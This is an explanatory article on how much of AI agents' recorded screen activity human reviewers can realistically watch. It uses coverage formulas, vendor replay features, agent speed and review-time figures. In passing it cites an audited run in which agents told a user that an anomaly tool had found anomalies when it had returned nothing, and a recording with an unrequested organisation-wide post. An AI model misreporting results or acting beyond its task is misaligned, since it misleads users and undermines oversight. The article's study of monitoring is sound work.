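# How much of AI agents' recorded screen activity people can review, and when review stops being oversight

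## Agent session recordings and the basic calculation

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. Companies use these agents to operate software designed for people, including insurance claims systems, patient record systems and old mainframe programs that other software cannot easily access. Whoever hosts the agent can store what appears on its screen as a session recording, which is a video or series of screenshots of one agent's run at a task. Vendors offer these recordings as a means of human oversight, reasoning that a person can look at what the agent did and then intervene or correct mistakes.

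The reasoning is sound enough for one agent and one attentive viewer. But a company that runs a hundred agents at once collects far more footage than a few people can watch, and those viewers miss things. How much oversight the recordings give depends on the share of the footage that somebody watches and the chance that the viewer notices a fault when it comes up.

### What the agent does, and what there is to record

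A computer-use agent works in a short, repeated cycle. Software takes a screenshot of the desktop and sends it to an AI model along with the task. The model picks the next action, such as clicking a button or typing text into a form. The software performs that action and takes a new screenshot, which starts the next cycle. Even a routine task like entering an invoice can take dozens of cycles.

Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents is a typical commercial version. It gives each agent its own Windows desktop in Amazon's cloud, while the customer supplies the agent and its AI model. *Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents*, a June 2026 release note from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists claims processing, patient record updates and trade settlement among the uses. The customer grants the agent two abilities, which AWS's *Learn more about agents accessing WorkSpaces*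 calls computer input (clicking, typing, scrolling) and computer vision (taking screenshots, at 1280 by 720 pixels). AWS's *Overview* of the connection divides a session into four stages. The agent proves its identity, connects and fetches a list of available tools, calls those tools to work the desktop, and ends the session. Taking a screenshot is a tool call, like moving the mouse.

Amazon charges for AI agents' WorkSpaces sessions by the second. According to AWS's *Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents FAQs*, a session starts when the agent connects and ends when it disconnects or goes idle. The unit that matters for review is the recorded hour, which is one hour of one agent's screen activity. Ten agents running for an hour produce ten recorded hours. A customer who records every session could estimate the total from the bill.

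### Amazon's session replay

In November 2026 Amazon added a replay function to the service as a public preview, before full release. The Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입*, reports that the service captures the screen just before the agent acts and assembles the captures into a video. It also produces an AI-written summary and a web-page report. AWS's programmers' reference, *AgentAccessConfig*, describes the package for each session as a video, a transcript and a report. The files are stored in a location the customer chooses in S3, Amazon's file storage service, where the customer's security and audit staff can review them afterwards, according to 최.

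Session replay is available only if the customer enables it and the agent has the computer-vision ability.

The same release changed how agents sign in. An agent can now act on behalf of a particular employee, with that employee's permissions, and the log records the agent's and the employee's identities separately. This helps reviewers, because a video of a wrong payment is more useful when it comes with the name of the person the agent was working for.

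Amazon's description of the replay function is more ambitious. Kerravala (2026), in *AWS re:Invent 2026*, quotes the company as promising "the same oversight over an agent that you have over the employees you manage." The comparison is a little odd, because few managers oversee their staff by watching recordings of their screens. They look at finished work, hear complaints, and rely on employees to ask when something seems wrong. A stored video provides none of this until someone opens it, and whether anyone has time to do so depends on staffing, which the replay function does not change.

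### Screenshots, continuous video and work off the screen

Unlike a replay made from screenshots, a continuous video captures the screen many times a second, whether or not the agent is doing anything. Some Amazon customers have long wanted continuous video of human users' sessions. AWS's *How to record a video of Amazon AppStream 2.0 streaming sessions* shows how to record it with FFmpeg, a free video program, on the desktop-streaming service that the agent product grew out of.

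The choice between stills and video affects what a reviewer can find. Stills miss whatever happens between captures, such as a warning that appears only briefly. If the service captures the screen only before each action, the result of the last action may also be missing, unless the agent took another screenshot before it finished. But stills are close to the images the model based its choices on, so they can be more useful than smooth video for working out why an agent clicked the wrong button. Mitchell (2026), in *Amazon WorkSpaces gains AI agent access for desktop apps*, says the stored screenshots show what the agent saw and help teams investigate unexpected behaviour.

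Stills also have no natural running time. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent performs 300 actions in an hour and the replay shows a still of each one for two seconds. The video lasts ten minutes, but a reviewer who watches all of it has covered one recorded hour, because recorded hours measure the agent's activity rather than the length of the file. The time saved may be smaller than it looks, since ten minutes of dense stills can take much longer than ten minutes to understand.

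Some of the agent's work never reaches the screen. Since June 2026, customers have been able to give agents on the Amazon service direct tools as well as visual ones. Mitchell explains that the direct tools let an agent read a file or query a database without opening a window. AWS's product page, *Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents*, presents them as the first choice for speed and cost, with the screen as the fallback. A direct call need not change anything on screen, so a person could watch a session's entire video and have no chance of noticing a fault in the call. Amazon's activity log, CloudTrail, can record these calls, but only if the customer has configured it to keep that level of detail. As agents move more of their steps to direct tools, the video will show less of their work, and reviewers will need the logs as well.

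### Watching live and reviewing later

Replay lets people review a session afterwards, and Amazon controls live viewing through a separate setting. Mitchell describes its three values. VIEW_ONLY lets a person observe the session, VIEW_STOP also lets them cut off the agent's access immediately, and DISABLED runs the agent with no live view. A company can therefore record everything without letting anyone watch live, or allow live viewing without keeping video.

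Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a product for agents that work inside a web browser, provides both a live view and a recording. The live view is a real-time video stream in which a person can take control from the agent and hand it back, according to AWS's *Live view and session replay (console)*. AWS's instructions for the product say the recording reaches the customer's storage when the session ends.

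Timing determines what each kind of viewing can stop. For example, if an agent is about to pay an invoice into the wrong bank account, a live viewer with a stop button can prevent the payment if they spot the wrong account number before the agent clicks to confirm. They may have only seconds to do so. After the click, stopping the session only prevents further mistakes. A live viewer without a stop button has to reach somebody who has one. A reviewer who opens the recording the next morning cannot prevent the payment, but can still try to get the money back, correct the agent's instructions, withdraw its permissions and look for the same error in other sessions.

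However, a live viewer has to be present while the agent works and has to go at the agent's pace. A later reviewer can pause, rewind, skip the dull parts and choose which sessions to open. According to Mitchell, Amazon suggests that VIEW_STOP is a likely starting point for development and testing. That seems sensible, because testing usually involves a few agents and a developer who is already at the desk, and neither condition holds for a large fleet in daily use.

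### What the recordings are for

People mean several things when they say that recordings provide oversight, and the amount of watching needed varies enormously between them.

To prevent harm, someone has to watch the agent live and be able to stop it. To catch incidents, reviewers have to find unreported faults early enough to limit the damage, and they can miss a fault in any session they don't watch. To estimate how often faults occur, a company can review a random sample of sessions, because it doesn't need to find every fault. The sample can be fairly small if faults are common.

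Reconstructing an event takes much less review. When a customer complains and somebody already knows which session to open, one person can watch that one recording. The company needs to have stored every recording, but almost none of them need to have been watched. Deterring misuse depends on influencing the people who give agents their tasks. An employee may decide against using an agent to copy customer records if the log lists the employee's name beside the agent's and there is a credible chance that someone will check it.

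Most of the uses that vendors describe involve reconstructing past events. AWS keeps screenshots "for debugging and audit", and the older guide to recording human users lists auditing administrators, troubleshooting and quality assurance. Citrix's *When session recording stops scaling* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells remote-desktop software, argues that recordings help teams establish what happened when ordinary logs are incomplete. It also concedes that "manual playback does not scale" in a large enterprise, because the important moments are buried in hours of video. Citrix has a commercial interest in the subject and the post contains no measurements, but the difficulty it describes follows from simple arithmetic that anyone can do for their own company.

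### Coverage and effective coverage

The calculation compares two amounts of footage over the same period, here a day. If N agents are each active for h hours, they produce R = N × h recorded hours. If m reviewers each get through q recorded hours, the team's reviewer capacity is K = m × q. Coverage, the share of all recorded hours that a person watches, is reviewer capacity divided by recorded hours:

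c = K ÷ R = (m × q) ÷ (N × h)

If capacity exceeds the footage, coverage is 1. The quantity q is measured in hours of agent activity, not hours of a reviewer's working day. The review ratio, which is the number of minutes a reviewer must work per minute of recording, converts between the two. At a review ratio of 2, a reviewer gets through three hours of recordings in six hours of work.

Watching a fault go by is not the same as noticing it. The detection rate, d, is the chance that a reviewer notices a fault that appears in footage they watch. Multiplying the two gives effective coverage:

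e = c × d

A reviewer can notice a fault only if it falls in the watched part of the footage, which has probability c, and must then spot it, which has probability d. Multiplying c by d gives e, the chance that review catches a given fault.

This reading assumes that the reviewers' choice of footage does not depend on where the faults are. That is true if they pick sessions at random. Reviewers with a good tip about where to look will do better than e, and those who stick to short and easy sessions may do worse. The reading also assumes that the fault is visible. If a fifth of all faults occur in direct tool calls that leave no trace on the screen, the chance of catching a fault of any kind from the video alone is four-fifths of e.

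The formula also assumes that no two reviewers watch the same hour. Having a second person check each watched session makes the verdict on it more reliable, but a fixed team then covers half as many hours and finds fewer faults overall. Two independent viewers together notice a fault with probability 1 − (1 − d)², which is less than twice d, so effective coverage falls from c × d to c × d × (1 − d/2). At a detection rate of 0.5, the loss is a quarter. It is probably larger in practice, because two people tend to overlook the same inconspicuous things.

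An illustrative company makes the quantities concrete. Its numbers are round assumptions, not measurements of any real firm.

| Input | Symbol | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running in parallel | N | 100 |
| Active hours per agent per day | h | 8 |
| Reviewers | m | 5 |
| Recorded hours each reviewer gets through per day | q | 4 |
| Detection rate | d | 0.5 |

With these inputs, effective coverage is only slightly above 1 percent, even though five full-time reviewers would be a generous staff for many companies. The result depends on every row of the table. For example, doubling the number of agents or halving the detection rate would halve it.

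## How many hours of recording agents produce

The illustrative company's 100 agents produce 800 recorded hours a day because each is active for eight hours. An agent can stay connected to its desktop for much longer than it is active, so it helps to split the active hours, h, into two parts. H is the number of hours the agent runs, and a is the share of that time in which it is working on the screen. Recorded hours per day are then

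R = N × H × a

We have to choose what the share a counts, because the screen doesn't change for most of a working agent's day. The model takes several seconds to choose each action, and the click is almost instant. Here, a covers the whole cycle of screenshot, choice and action, but not the time when the agent is waiting for a person or has nothing to do. A continuous video also includes this waiting and idle time, so the raw footage comes to N × H.

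| Agents | Active 8 hours a day | Active 24 hours a day | Connected 24 hours, active a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 240 | 48 |
| 100 | 800 | 2,400 | 480 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 24,000 | 4,800 |

A thousand agents that each work an eight-hour day produce about eleven months of continuous footage every day. A fleet that works around the clock all week produces 4.2 times as much as one that works a 40-hour week. The last column shows how much the total depends on a. Agents that run around the clock but mostly wait produce fewer recorded hours than agents that work steadily for eight hours a day.

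### Anthropic's count of agent hours

In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published a detailed count of its own agents' hours. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compares those hours with the hours the company's employees worked. It draws on employment records, AI use logs, measures of output for different jobs, staff surveys, Slack message patterns, calendars, interviewers' scorecards and interviews with 17 employees.

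박 (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains how the researchers counted hours. They counted only interactive sessions that employees had started themselves. They included the hours of subagents, which are helper agents that a main agent starts to do part of a job. They counted the time the model spent generating output and its tools spent running, but dropped any wait longer than 30 minutes. They calculated human hours by multiplying the number of employees by 40 hours a week.

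By August 2026, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every employee hour. In its research organisations the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Dominguez's *The Agent Workforce Kit* (2026). He adds that agent hours first passed human hours in March, on a broader count that included autonomous sessions, which run without an employee directing them. The six-to-one ratio excludes fleets of fully autonomous agents, as 华尔街见闻's Chinese news report on the study, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, points out, so Anthropic's total was higher.

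These ratios also give a rough idea of how many agents people run at once. At six agent hours per employee hour, an employee working a 40-hour week generates 240 agent hours, equal to six agents running throughout those 40 hours or 1.4 running around the clock. For research staff, the corresponding figures are 19 and 4.5 agents. Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees, according to the *Fortune* article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At six to one, they would generate about 840,000 agent hours a week, equal to 5,000 agents running around the clock. This estimate is rough because it combines an August ratio with an October headcount, and averages don't show the peaks.

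Subagents make these numbers harder to control because starting one agent may set off several streams of work. A company therefore can't find N by asking its staff how many agents they have open.

Strictly, none of these are recorded hours. Dominguez says much of the work is done by fleets of agents that fill in software tests, maintain infrastructure code and translate whole codebases, which an agent can do without looking at a screen. A company whose agents enter claims into an old Windows program would record nearly all of their work, but it may run far fewer agents.

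Anthropic is also a poor guide to the average employer because it builds the models, has reorganised its work around them, and tripled in size within a year. The ratio is better evidence of how high agent hours can go than of how high they are in most offices. Wilmers and colleagues argue that a company at the frontier of AI adoption could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. They may be right, but this is a forecast. Outsiders also can't check the underlying count because, as 박 notes, Anthropic released only aggregate figures and charts.

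### Time spent waiting for people

In interactive sessions, agents at Anthropic spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time waiting for a person to respond. An agent stops when it finishes a piece of work, asks a question or requests permission, and it stays idle until its user comes back from a meeting or from another agent.

Suppose 100 agents each stay connected for eight hours and spend 80 percent of that time waiting. Their continuous videos total 800 hours, but only 160 of those hours show any work. A company that plans its reviewing from the length of its video files would overestimate the job fivefold. Replays made from stills have less of this problem, because a waiting agent performs no actions. Amazon also cuts some of the waiting by ending a session when the agent goes idle.

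Software can cut the still stretches out of a continuous video by comparing each frame with the one before, but this loses useful evidence if the software doesn't record how long they lasted. If an agent asks an employee to approve a payment and the employee approves it one second later, the short gap suggests that the employee didn't read the request. With the pauses removed, that approval looks the same as one made after ten minutes. Saving the time of each frame avoids this and takes almost no extra storage.

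The 80 percent figure also makes the six-to-one ratio harder to interpret, because the agent hours in that ratio may include waits shorter than 30 minutes. If they don't, every employee hour came with six hours of real agent work. If they do, the real work could have been as little as 1.2 hours, a fifth of six. About 17 employees could generate the illustrative company's 800 recorded hours a day at the six-hour rate, but it would take about 83 at the 1.2-hour rate. Five full-time reviewers would be an unusually large number for a company of 17 people and a heavy commitment even for one of 83.

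An agent that waits as much as Anthropic's interactive agents do would be active for only 4.8 hours a day, even if it stayed connected around the clock. The illustrative company's agents are active for eight hours a day, so they must be of a different kind, taking invoices or claims from a queue and rarely stopping to ask questions. Agents of this kind produce the most footage, and people look at them least while they work.

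Agents could spend less time waiting at companies like Anthropic too. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it does, managers will want agents to ask fewer questions. That would remove moments when a person used to look at the work, and raising a from 0.2 towards 1 in this way would multiply the recorded hours by up to five without adding any agents.

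### How long it would take to read everything

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated that even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. They counted each output token (a word fragment produced by the model) from the interactive sessions as 0.75 words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

The average covers a wide range. Hochstein lists how many hours a person would need to read one week's output in four groups of departments, and readers can use the assumptions to calculate the number of words from those hours.

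| Department | Reading hours per person per week | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6,360,000 |

A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer who read day and night would get through about 40 percent of the output.

The estimate assumes a single reading at a steady 250 words a minute, with no time to check that a file contains what the agent claims, look up a figure, or reread a difficult paragraph. That speed is reasonable for ordinary prose but very optimistic for contracts or program code. However, much of what agents write is running commentary that nobody needs to read in full, so adequate supervision could take far fewer hours.

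These figures are for text and shouldn't be treated as hours of video. A reader can skim a page or search it for a name, whereas someone watching a screen recording has to find the relevant moment first. The amount of text is also a poor guide to the amount of screen activity. An agent that spends an hour clicking through a patient record system might write only a few hundred words, which take two minutes to read and may not mention that it ticked a wrong box.

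Anthropic's employees had good reason to know what their agents were doing, but they responded by turning to software rather than reading more. They built dashboards, wrote standing instructions and set agents to review other agents. The researchers call this meta-work, and its share of interactive sessions rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they come from an automatic classifier that sorted 2,000 one-line chat summaries.

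### How fast agents act

To work out how much an agent did, a company needs to know the agent's speed as well as the number of hours recorded. That speed has changed a great deal since 2025.

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed Agent S2, then a leading open-source agent, on 37 tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of everyday desktop tasks. One task, which was to create a user account with access to a single folder, took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, or at least 48 seconds a step. Changing two paragraphs to double spacing took an agent 12 minutes, compared with less than 30 seconds for a typical person.

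The agent spent between 75 and 94 percent of that time, depending on the application, planning its next step and reflecting on whether the last one had worked. Clicking and typing took only about 1 or 2 percent. Steps late in a task could take three times as long as early ones, because the agent sent the model the history of all previous steps each time. A continuous video of such a session would have shown an unchanging desktop almost the whole time.

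By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading agents, was averaging 90 seconds a task on the same test, with a score of 90.8 percent on its low reasoning setting. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) reported this in *cua-speedrun*, which ran 56 combinations of model and settings on identical virtual machines. On OSWorld2, a set of much longer tasks, Astra on its high setting took 914 seconds, or about 15 minutes, and scored 75 percent.

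Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, one of the slower models in the comparison, took 8.8 seconds per step on its low reasoning setting (492 seconds and 56 steps for an average task) and 8.2 seconds per step on medium (268 seconds and 32.5 steps). The extra reasoning shortened the task because the model made fewer useless attempts, such as repeatedly trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

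Separate timings suggest a similar speed. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 6.5 seconds on OSWorld between an agent seeing the screen and acting. Aggarwal and colleagues put the time from the action to the next screenshot at 2 to 3 seconds on typical systems. Together these make 8.5 to 9.5 seconds per action, or about 380 to 420 actions an hour.

| | Agent S2, one 2025 task | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, low setting, 2026 |
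|---|---|---|
| Seconds per action | 48 | 8.8 |
| Actions per recorded hour | 75 | 410 |
| Length of a 50-action task | 40 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Actions in 800 recorded hours | 60,000 | 328,000 |

The comparison is loose because it sets one long task against an average over 50 tasks, but that difference can't explain so large a gap. Agents now work at closer to a human pace. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested automated judges on 166 hours of human screen recordings, in which people performed roughly ten actions a minute, compared with about seven for the Gemini model.

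Whether faster agents produce less footage depends on how the company uses the time they save. If it has a fixed number of invoices to enter, the agents finish sooner and there is less footage. If it gives them more work until they are busy all day again, the footage stays at 800 hours and each hour contains more than five times as many actions. If, for illustration, one action in a thousand is a mistake, the 800 hours would contain 60 mistakes at the older speed and 328 at the newer one. Reviewers who covered the same share of the hours as before, and noticed the same share of the mistakes they saw, would miss more than five times as many.

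Faster agents also fit many more tasks into the same amount of footage. At 90 seconds a task, 800 recorded hours contain 32,000 tasks, compared with about 3,200 at 15 minutes a task. Each task has its own instruction, which a reviewer has to know to judge whether the agent did the right thing.

Developers usually program a fixed pause after each action so that the screen can catch up, which lengthens recordings regardless of the agent's abilities. Su and colleagues found pauses ranging from zero to ten seconds in the official OSWorld scripts. Over 50 actions, a ten-second pause adds more than eight minutes of video in which the agent does nothing. They built a small model that monitors the screen and signals the agent to continue when the page is ready. In a test on 100 tasks, it cut the share of time lost to idle waiting and mistimed steps from 16.3 to 7.7 percent, with about the same success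 rate. A company that adopted something similar would get slightly shorter recordings of the same work.

However, removing delays doesn't always help. Aggarwal and colleagues built a system that returned a screenshot within 28 milliseconds of an action. GPT-6 Astra sometimes received a screenshot taken before the program had responded, for example before the "Save As" window had opened, and had to wait and take another. Recordings of agents on such a system would contain extra screenshots in which nothing had changed, so counting screenshots would overstate the number of actions the agent took.

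### The cost of keeping footage and the cost of watching it

Companies can afford to keep all of this. Suppose, again for illustration, that an agent performs 400 actions an hour, that each action is recorded as one still image of a quarter of a megabyte, and that storage costs 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month. One recorded hour takes up 100 megabytes. The illustrative company's 800 hours a day take up 80 gigabytes, and keeping one day's footage for a year costs $24.

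Paying people $30 an hour to watch that day's footage once, at one hour of work per recorded hour, would cost $24,000, a thousand times as much as storing it for a year. Storage would still be much cheaper under other assumptions. If the company kept continuous video that took up twenty times as much space, the year's storage would cost $480, or 2 percent of the cost of watching, so the company could easily afford to store everything.

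Watching the recordings is expensive even compared with running the agents. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 11 cents in model fees for a task of about two minutes, or around $3 an hour. GPT-6 Astra cost $7.39 per 15-minute task, or about $29 an hour. Paying a viewer $30 for every recorded hour would raise the cost of the Gemini agent from $3 to $33 an hour and roughly double the cost of the Astra agent.

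## How many hours of recording a reviewer can get through

The $24,000 estimate assumed that a person can watch one recorded hour in one hour of work. Most reviewers will be slower, because they have to stop, rewind and look things up, and they can't spend their whole shift watching. The number of recorded hours that one reviewer gets through in a day is

q = (shift − breaks, handover and notes) ÷ review ratio

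Each reviewer at the illustrative company works eight hours a day and spends two of them on breaks, handover and notes. At a review ratio of 1.5, a reviewer can watch four recorded hours in the remaining six. Five reviewers can therefore watch 20 recorded hours a day, while the agents produce 800. Watching everything would take 200 reviewers, or two for every agent.

### What determines the review ratio

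A reviewer who plays a video at normal speed and never stops has a review ratio of 1. Playing it at double speed halves the ratio, and pausing to compare an account number with an invoice raises it. The ratio also depends on what the reviewer is looking for. A reviewer can quickly see that an agent opened a program it had no reason to use, but checking whether it copied forty figures correctly takes longer because the reviewer has to check each one.

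Short runs take a long time to review for their length, because the reviewer has to open each one and read the agent's instruction first. Suppose this takes s minutes, and watching then takes w minutes per minute of recording. For a run that lasts L minutes, the review ratio is

w + s ÷ L

If s and w are both 1, the ratio is 1.07 for a 15-minute run and 1.67 for a 90-second run. Leading agents now finish simple desktop tasks in about 90 seconds. Someone reviewing runs that short would spend 40 percent of the time opening files and reading instructions.

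A company that measures its own ratio shouldn't subtract note-taking from the shift if its measured times already include writing up the verdict, because that would count the notes twice.

### Measured review times

Two groups of researchers reported in 2026 how long people took to review agents' runs. Both gave their reviewers text traces (written logs of an agent's reasoning, actions and results) rather than video.

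In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) audited 225 runs in which teams of agents answered questions about industrial equipment, such as whether the water flow in a chiller had been abnormal. Reviewers took about 8 to 12 minutes per run, so one person could review 30 to 45 runs in six hours. They received each run as a PDF, read the task, and checked at every step whether the right agent was doing the work and whether its reasoning fitted the results. They recorded whether the agents had made something up, skipped a necessary step or strayed from the task, where the problem began, and why they thought so. They then compared their findings with an AI model's verdict on the same run.

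*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports longer times, about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 minutes for a run in which an agent wrote code to analyse data. Its three reviewers each had more than ten years' experience in data science, and they had the narrower job of checking steps that AI models had already marked because they looked wrong. They decided whether each mark was in the right place and whether the model had explained the error properly. They skipped runs with no marks and didn't have to search for errors the models had missed. At these speeds, a reviewer would finish 18 customer-service runs or 12 coding runs in six hours.

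Checking marked errors took longer than looking for errors from scratch, but the runs differed, so the comparison doesn't show that marking errors slows people down. Still, a reviewer often has to read much of a run to judge a single step, even when that step is marked.

Neither group says how long the agents took, so it isn't possible to calculate a review ratio from their figures. Pisupati and colleagues do cite a well-known set of software-repair tasks on which annotating one agent's run took about two hours, while an experienced engineer would need about one hour to do the task. Annotating runs for research is more thorough than a routine check, but a company that reviewed its agents this carefully would spend more staff time checking the work than it would take to do it by hand.

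Figures from Lù and colleagues imply that each hour of their screen recordings of people at work took between 1.3 and 8.7 hours to review, depending on what the reviewers had to check. Those reviewers used screenshots and a log of actions as well as video. The illustrative ratio of 1.5 is close to the fast end of this range, so the company's 4 recorded hours per reviewer may be too optimistic for careful work.

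Reviewing a text trace could take more or less time than reviewing a video. Text is easier to search and skim, but a trace also contains pages of reasoning that a video wouldn't. Some faults are much easier to see in text. In one run from Badave and colleagues' audit, the anomaly detection tool returned nothing, but the agents told the user it had found anomalies. The trace shows the empty result directly above the false answer. In a video, a reviewer would have to notice that no result had appeared.

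### Limits on continuous watching

People tend to miss more the longer they watch, and some authorities limit how long they may watch without a break. Airport security is the clearest case. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), cabin baggage screeners should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, and must then stop reviewing images for at least 10 minutes. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2023), the EU's law database, contains the same limit for hold baggage. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended the security rules in February 2026 but left both limits unchanged.

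Advice for CCTV control rooms is similar but looser. ProtectUK's *Tactic IB5* (2023), security guidance on a British police website, recommends that operators take a break after 20 minutes of monitoring their screens, but doesn't say how long the break should be. *Human Factors of CCTV*, a survey of research, also recommends frequent breaks, but it describes the evidence as limited and suggests only following the general guidelines for screen work. *Applying psychological science to the CCTV review process* (Hillstrom, Hope and Nee, 2008), a study for Britain's Home Office, found that workplaces set watching periods from 20 minutes to a few hours.

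Reviewers who alternate 20 minutes on and 10 minutes off spend two-thirds of their time watching. If the illustrative company applied this pattern to the six hours left after breaks, handover and notes, each reviewer would watch for four hours a day and get through 2.7 hours of recording instead of 4.

The loss is smaller if reviewers use the ten-minute gaps for their notes and breaks, which the airport rule allows because it only prohibits reviewing images. An eight-hour shift then contains 5 hours and 20 minutes of watching, enough for about 3.6 recorded hours, but no break can be longer than ten minutes, including lunch. The team's capacity would fall from 20 recorded hours a day to between 13 and 18.

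A strict timer would also interrupt reviewers at bad moments. At a review ratio of 1.5, a 15-minute run takes 22.5 minutes to review, so the limit would stop the reviewer shortly before the end, when the agent may be submitting the form or sending the payment. Hillstrom and colleagues recommend that reviewers take short, regular breaks but choose when to take them.

The EU limit applies only to an uninterrupted flow of images, which is a fairly good description of watching agents live. A reviewer of recordings can pause at any time and has to stop between runs to read the next instruction, so there is less reason to hold that reviewer to exactly 20 minutes.

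A company could try to recover the lost capacity with longer shifts. But Intersec's *Watching brief*, an article in a security trade magazine, quotes British government guidance that 12-hour shifts in control rooms may pose a greater risk to health and performance than eight-hour ones. Its author runs a monitoring business that limits its operators to nine hours.

### Reviewing screenshots instead of video

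Reviewers can get through far more activity if they look at still images. Suppose each agent acts once every 10 seconds, which is close to the speed of current agents, and the replay contains one image per action. The company's 800 recorded hours then contain 288,000 images. At two seconds an image, looking at all of them takes 160 hours, a review ratio of 0.2. Each reviewer could cover 30 recorded hours a day, so 27 reviewers could look at every image.

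However, someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in only about eight words in two seconds. That may be enough to notice an error message or the wrong program, but it is too little to check an insurance claim.

Airport screeners take longer, even though they look for the same kinds of objects in every bag. They spend 3 to 5 seconds on an average X-ray image at a busy checkpoint, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*. At that speed, the 288,000 screenshots would take 240 to 400 hours. But unlike X-ray images of different bags, consecutive screenshots are often nearly identical. If software outlined what had changed, two seconds might be enough for many of them.

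The 160 hours also leave out the time spent reading each task's instructions. If each task lasts 90 seconds, the day's recordings contain 32,000 tasks, and reading the instructions for 15 seconds per task would add 133 hours. If each task lasts 15 minutes, reading them would add only 13 hours.

The table compares these ways of reviewing, assuming each reviewer has six hours a day to review. The rows for still images include only the time spent looking at the images.

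| Way of reviewing | Review ratio | Recorded hours per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed for 800 recorded hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stills, 2 seconds each | 0.2 | 30 | 27 |
| Stills, 5 seconds each | 0.5 | 12 | 67 |
| Video at normal speed, no pauses | 1 | 6 | 134 |
| Illustrative company | 1.5 | 4 | 200 |
| Slowest review in Lù and colleagues' figures | 8.7 | 0.7 | 1,160 |

The faster methods give the reviewer less information. A set of stills misses anything that happens between captures. It also doesn't show how long the agent paused, what it scrolled past, or, unless the replay marks clicks, which of two neighbouring buttons it clicked. Reviewers also need the action log to fill some of these gaps, and reading it takes more time.

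Looking only at the last screenshot of each run would be faster still, but it is a poor test of whether the agent did the right thing. When Lù and colleagues gave an automated judge only the instruction and the final screenshot, its accuracy was no better than chance. Their test is unusually hard because the failed examples are competent recordings of a slightly different task, but a final screenshot can also fail to show mistakes in ordinary runs. One of their recordings includes an unrequested post to a channel that everyone in the organisation could read, and a final screenshot of the finished work might not show that kind of post.

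### Watching several screens at once

A reviewer could also play several recordings side by side. Hillstrom and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment in which people watched scenes from in and around a prison and looked for particular events, such as someone throwing an object. Viewers noticed every event with one screen, 84 percent with four screens and 76 percent with nine. On these figures, a person watching nine screens would notice almost seven times as many events per hour as a person watching one.

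It would be unwise to expect the same from people watching agents' desktops. A wrong digit in a form doesn't attract attention the way a thrown object does, and the viewer would have to remember a different instruction for each screen. In a related experiment, viewers missed only 3 percent of moving targets across 16 screens when the scenes had almost no movement, but they did substantially worse when the scenes were busy. Nine agents that each act every 10 seconds together produce almost one action a second.

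Watching several screens can also slow people down. In another experiment that Hillstrom and colleagues describe, people monitoring three motorway cameras spotted about as many stopped cars as people monitoring one, but took longer to respond. The delay wouldn't matter much to someone reviewing yesterday's recordings, but a live viewer with a few seconds to stop a payment could act too late.

### Fan-out

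A person supervising live agents doesn't have to watch any of them continuously, and can check each one in turn instead. Researchers who study the supervision of robots have a measure for this called fan-out, which is the number of machines one person can keep supervised at once. Olsen and Goodrich proposed a simple formula for it in 2003:

fan-out = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each check takes) + 1

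If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and each check takes 5 minutes, the fan-out, or the number of agents one supervisor can handle, is 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5. While the first agent works alone, the supervisor can check the other four and return to the first as its 20 minutes run out.

This is an upper limit, because it leaves the supervisor no spare time and assumes the agents need attention one after another. If all five need a check at once, the last one waits 20 minutes. By then it has gone 40 minutes without a check, twice as long as it should.

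Later researchers corrected the formula to account for waiting and for the time people need to switch between machines. If the supervisor needs a minute to recall what each agent was doing, a check takes 6 minutes and the fan-out falls to 4.3, or four agents in practice. If the supervisor also followed the airport pattern of 20 minutes on and 10 minutes off, the fan-out would fall to about three.

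Switching can also affect accuracy. In experiments by Hillstrom and colleagues, people lost track of a visual search when they had to do a different search partway through, but not when they passively looked at an unrelated scene. The displays were simple shapes, so the effect on people checking software is uncertain, but moving from one agent's task to another's is much more like doing a second search than looking at a picture.

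At a fan-out of five, the illustrative company would need 20 supervisors on duty for its 100 agents. If it moved its five reviewers to live supervision, each would be responsible for 20 agents. By the formula, if each agent could be left alone for 20 minutes, a check could last only a little over a minute. Five-minute checks would be possible only if every agent were safe on its own for 95 minutes.

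Fan-out also doesn't measure coverage, the share of each agent's activity that the supervisor sees. A supervisor with five agents watches each one for 5 minutes out of every 25, or a fifth of its activity. Leaving the other four-fifths unwatched is acceptable only if the agent is safe to leave alone, which the formula assumes.

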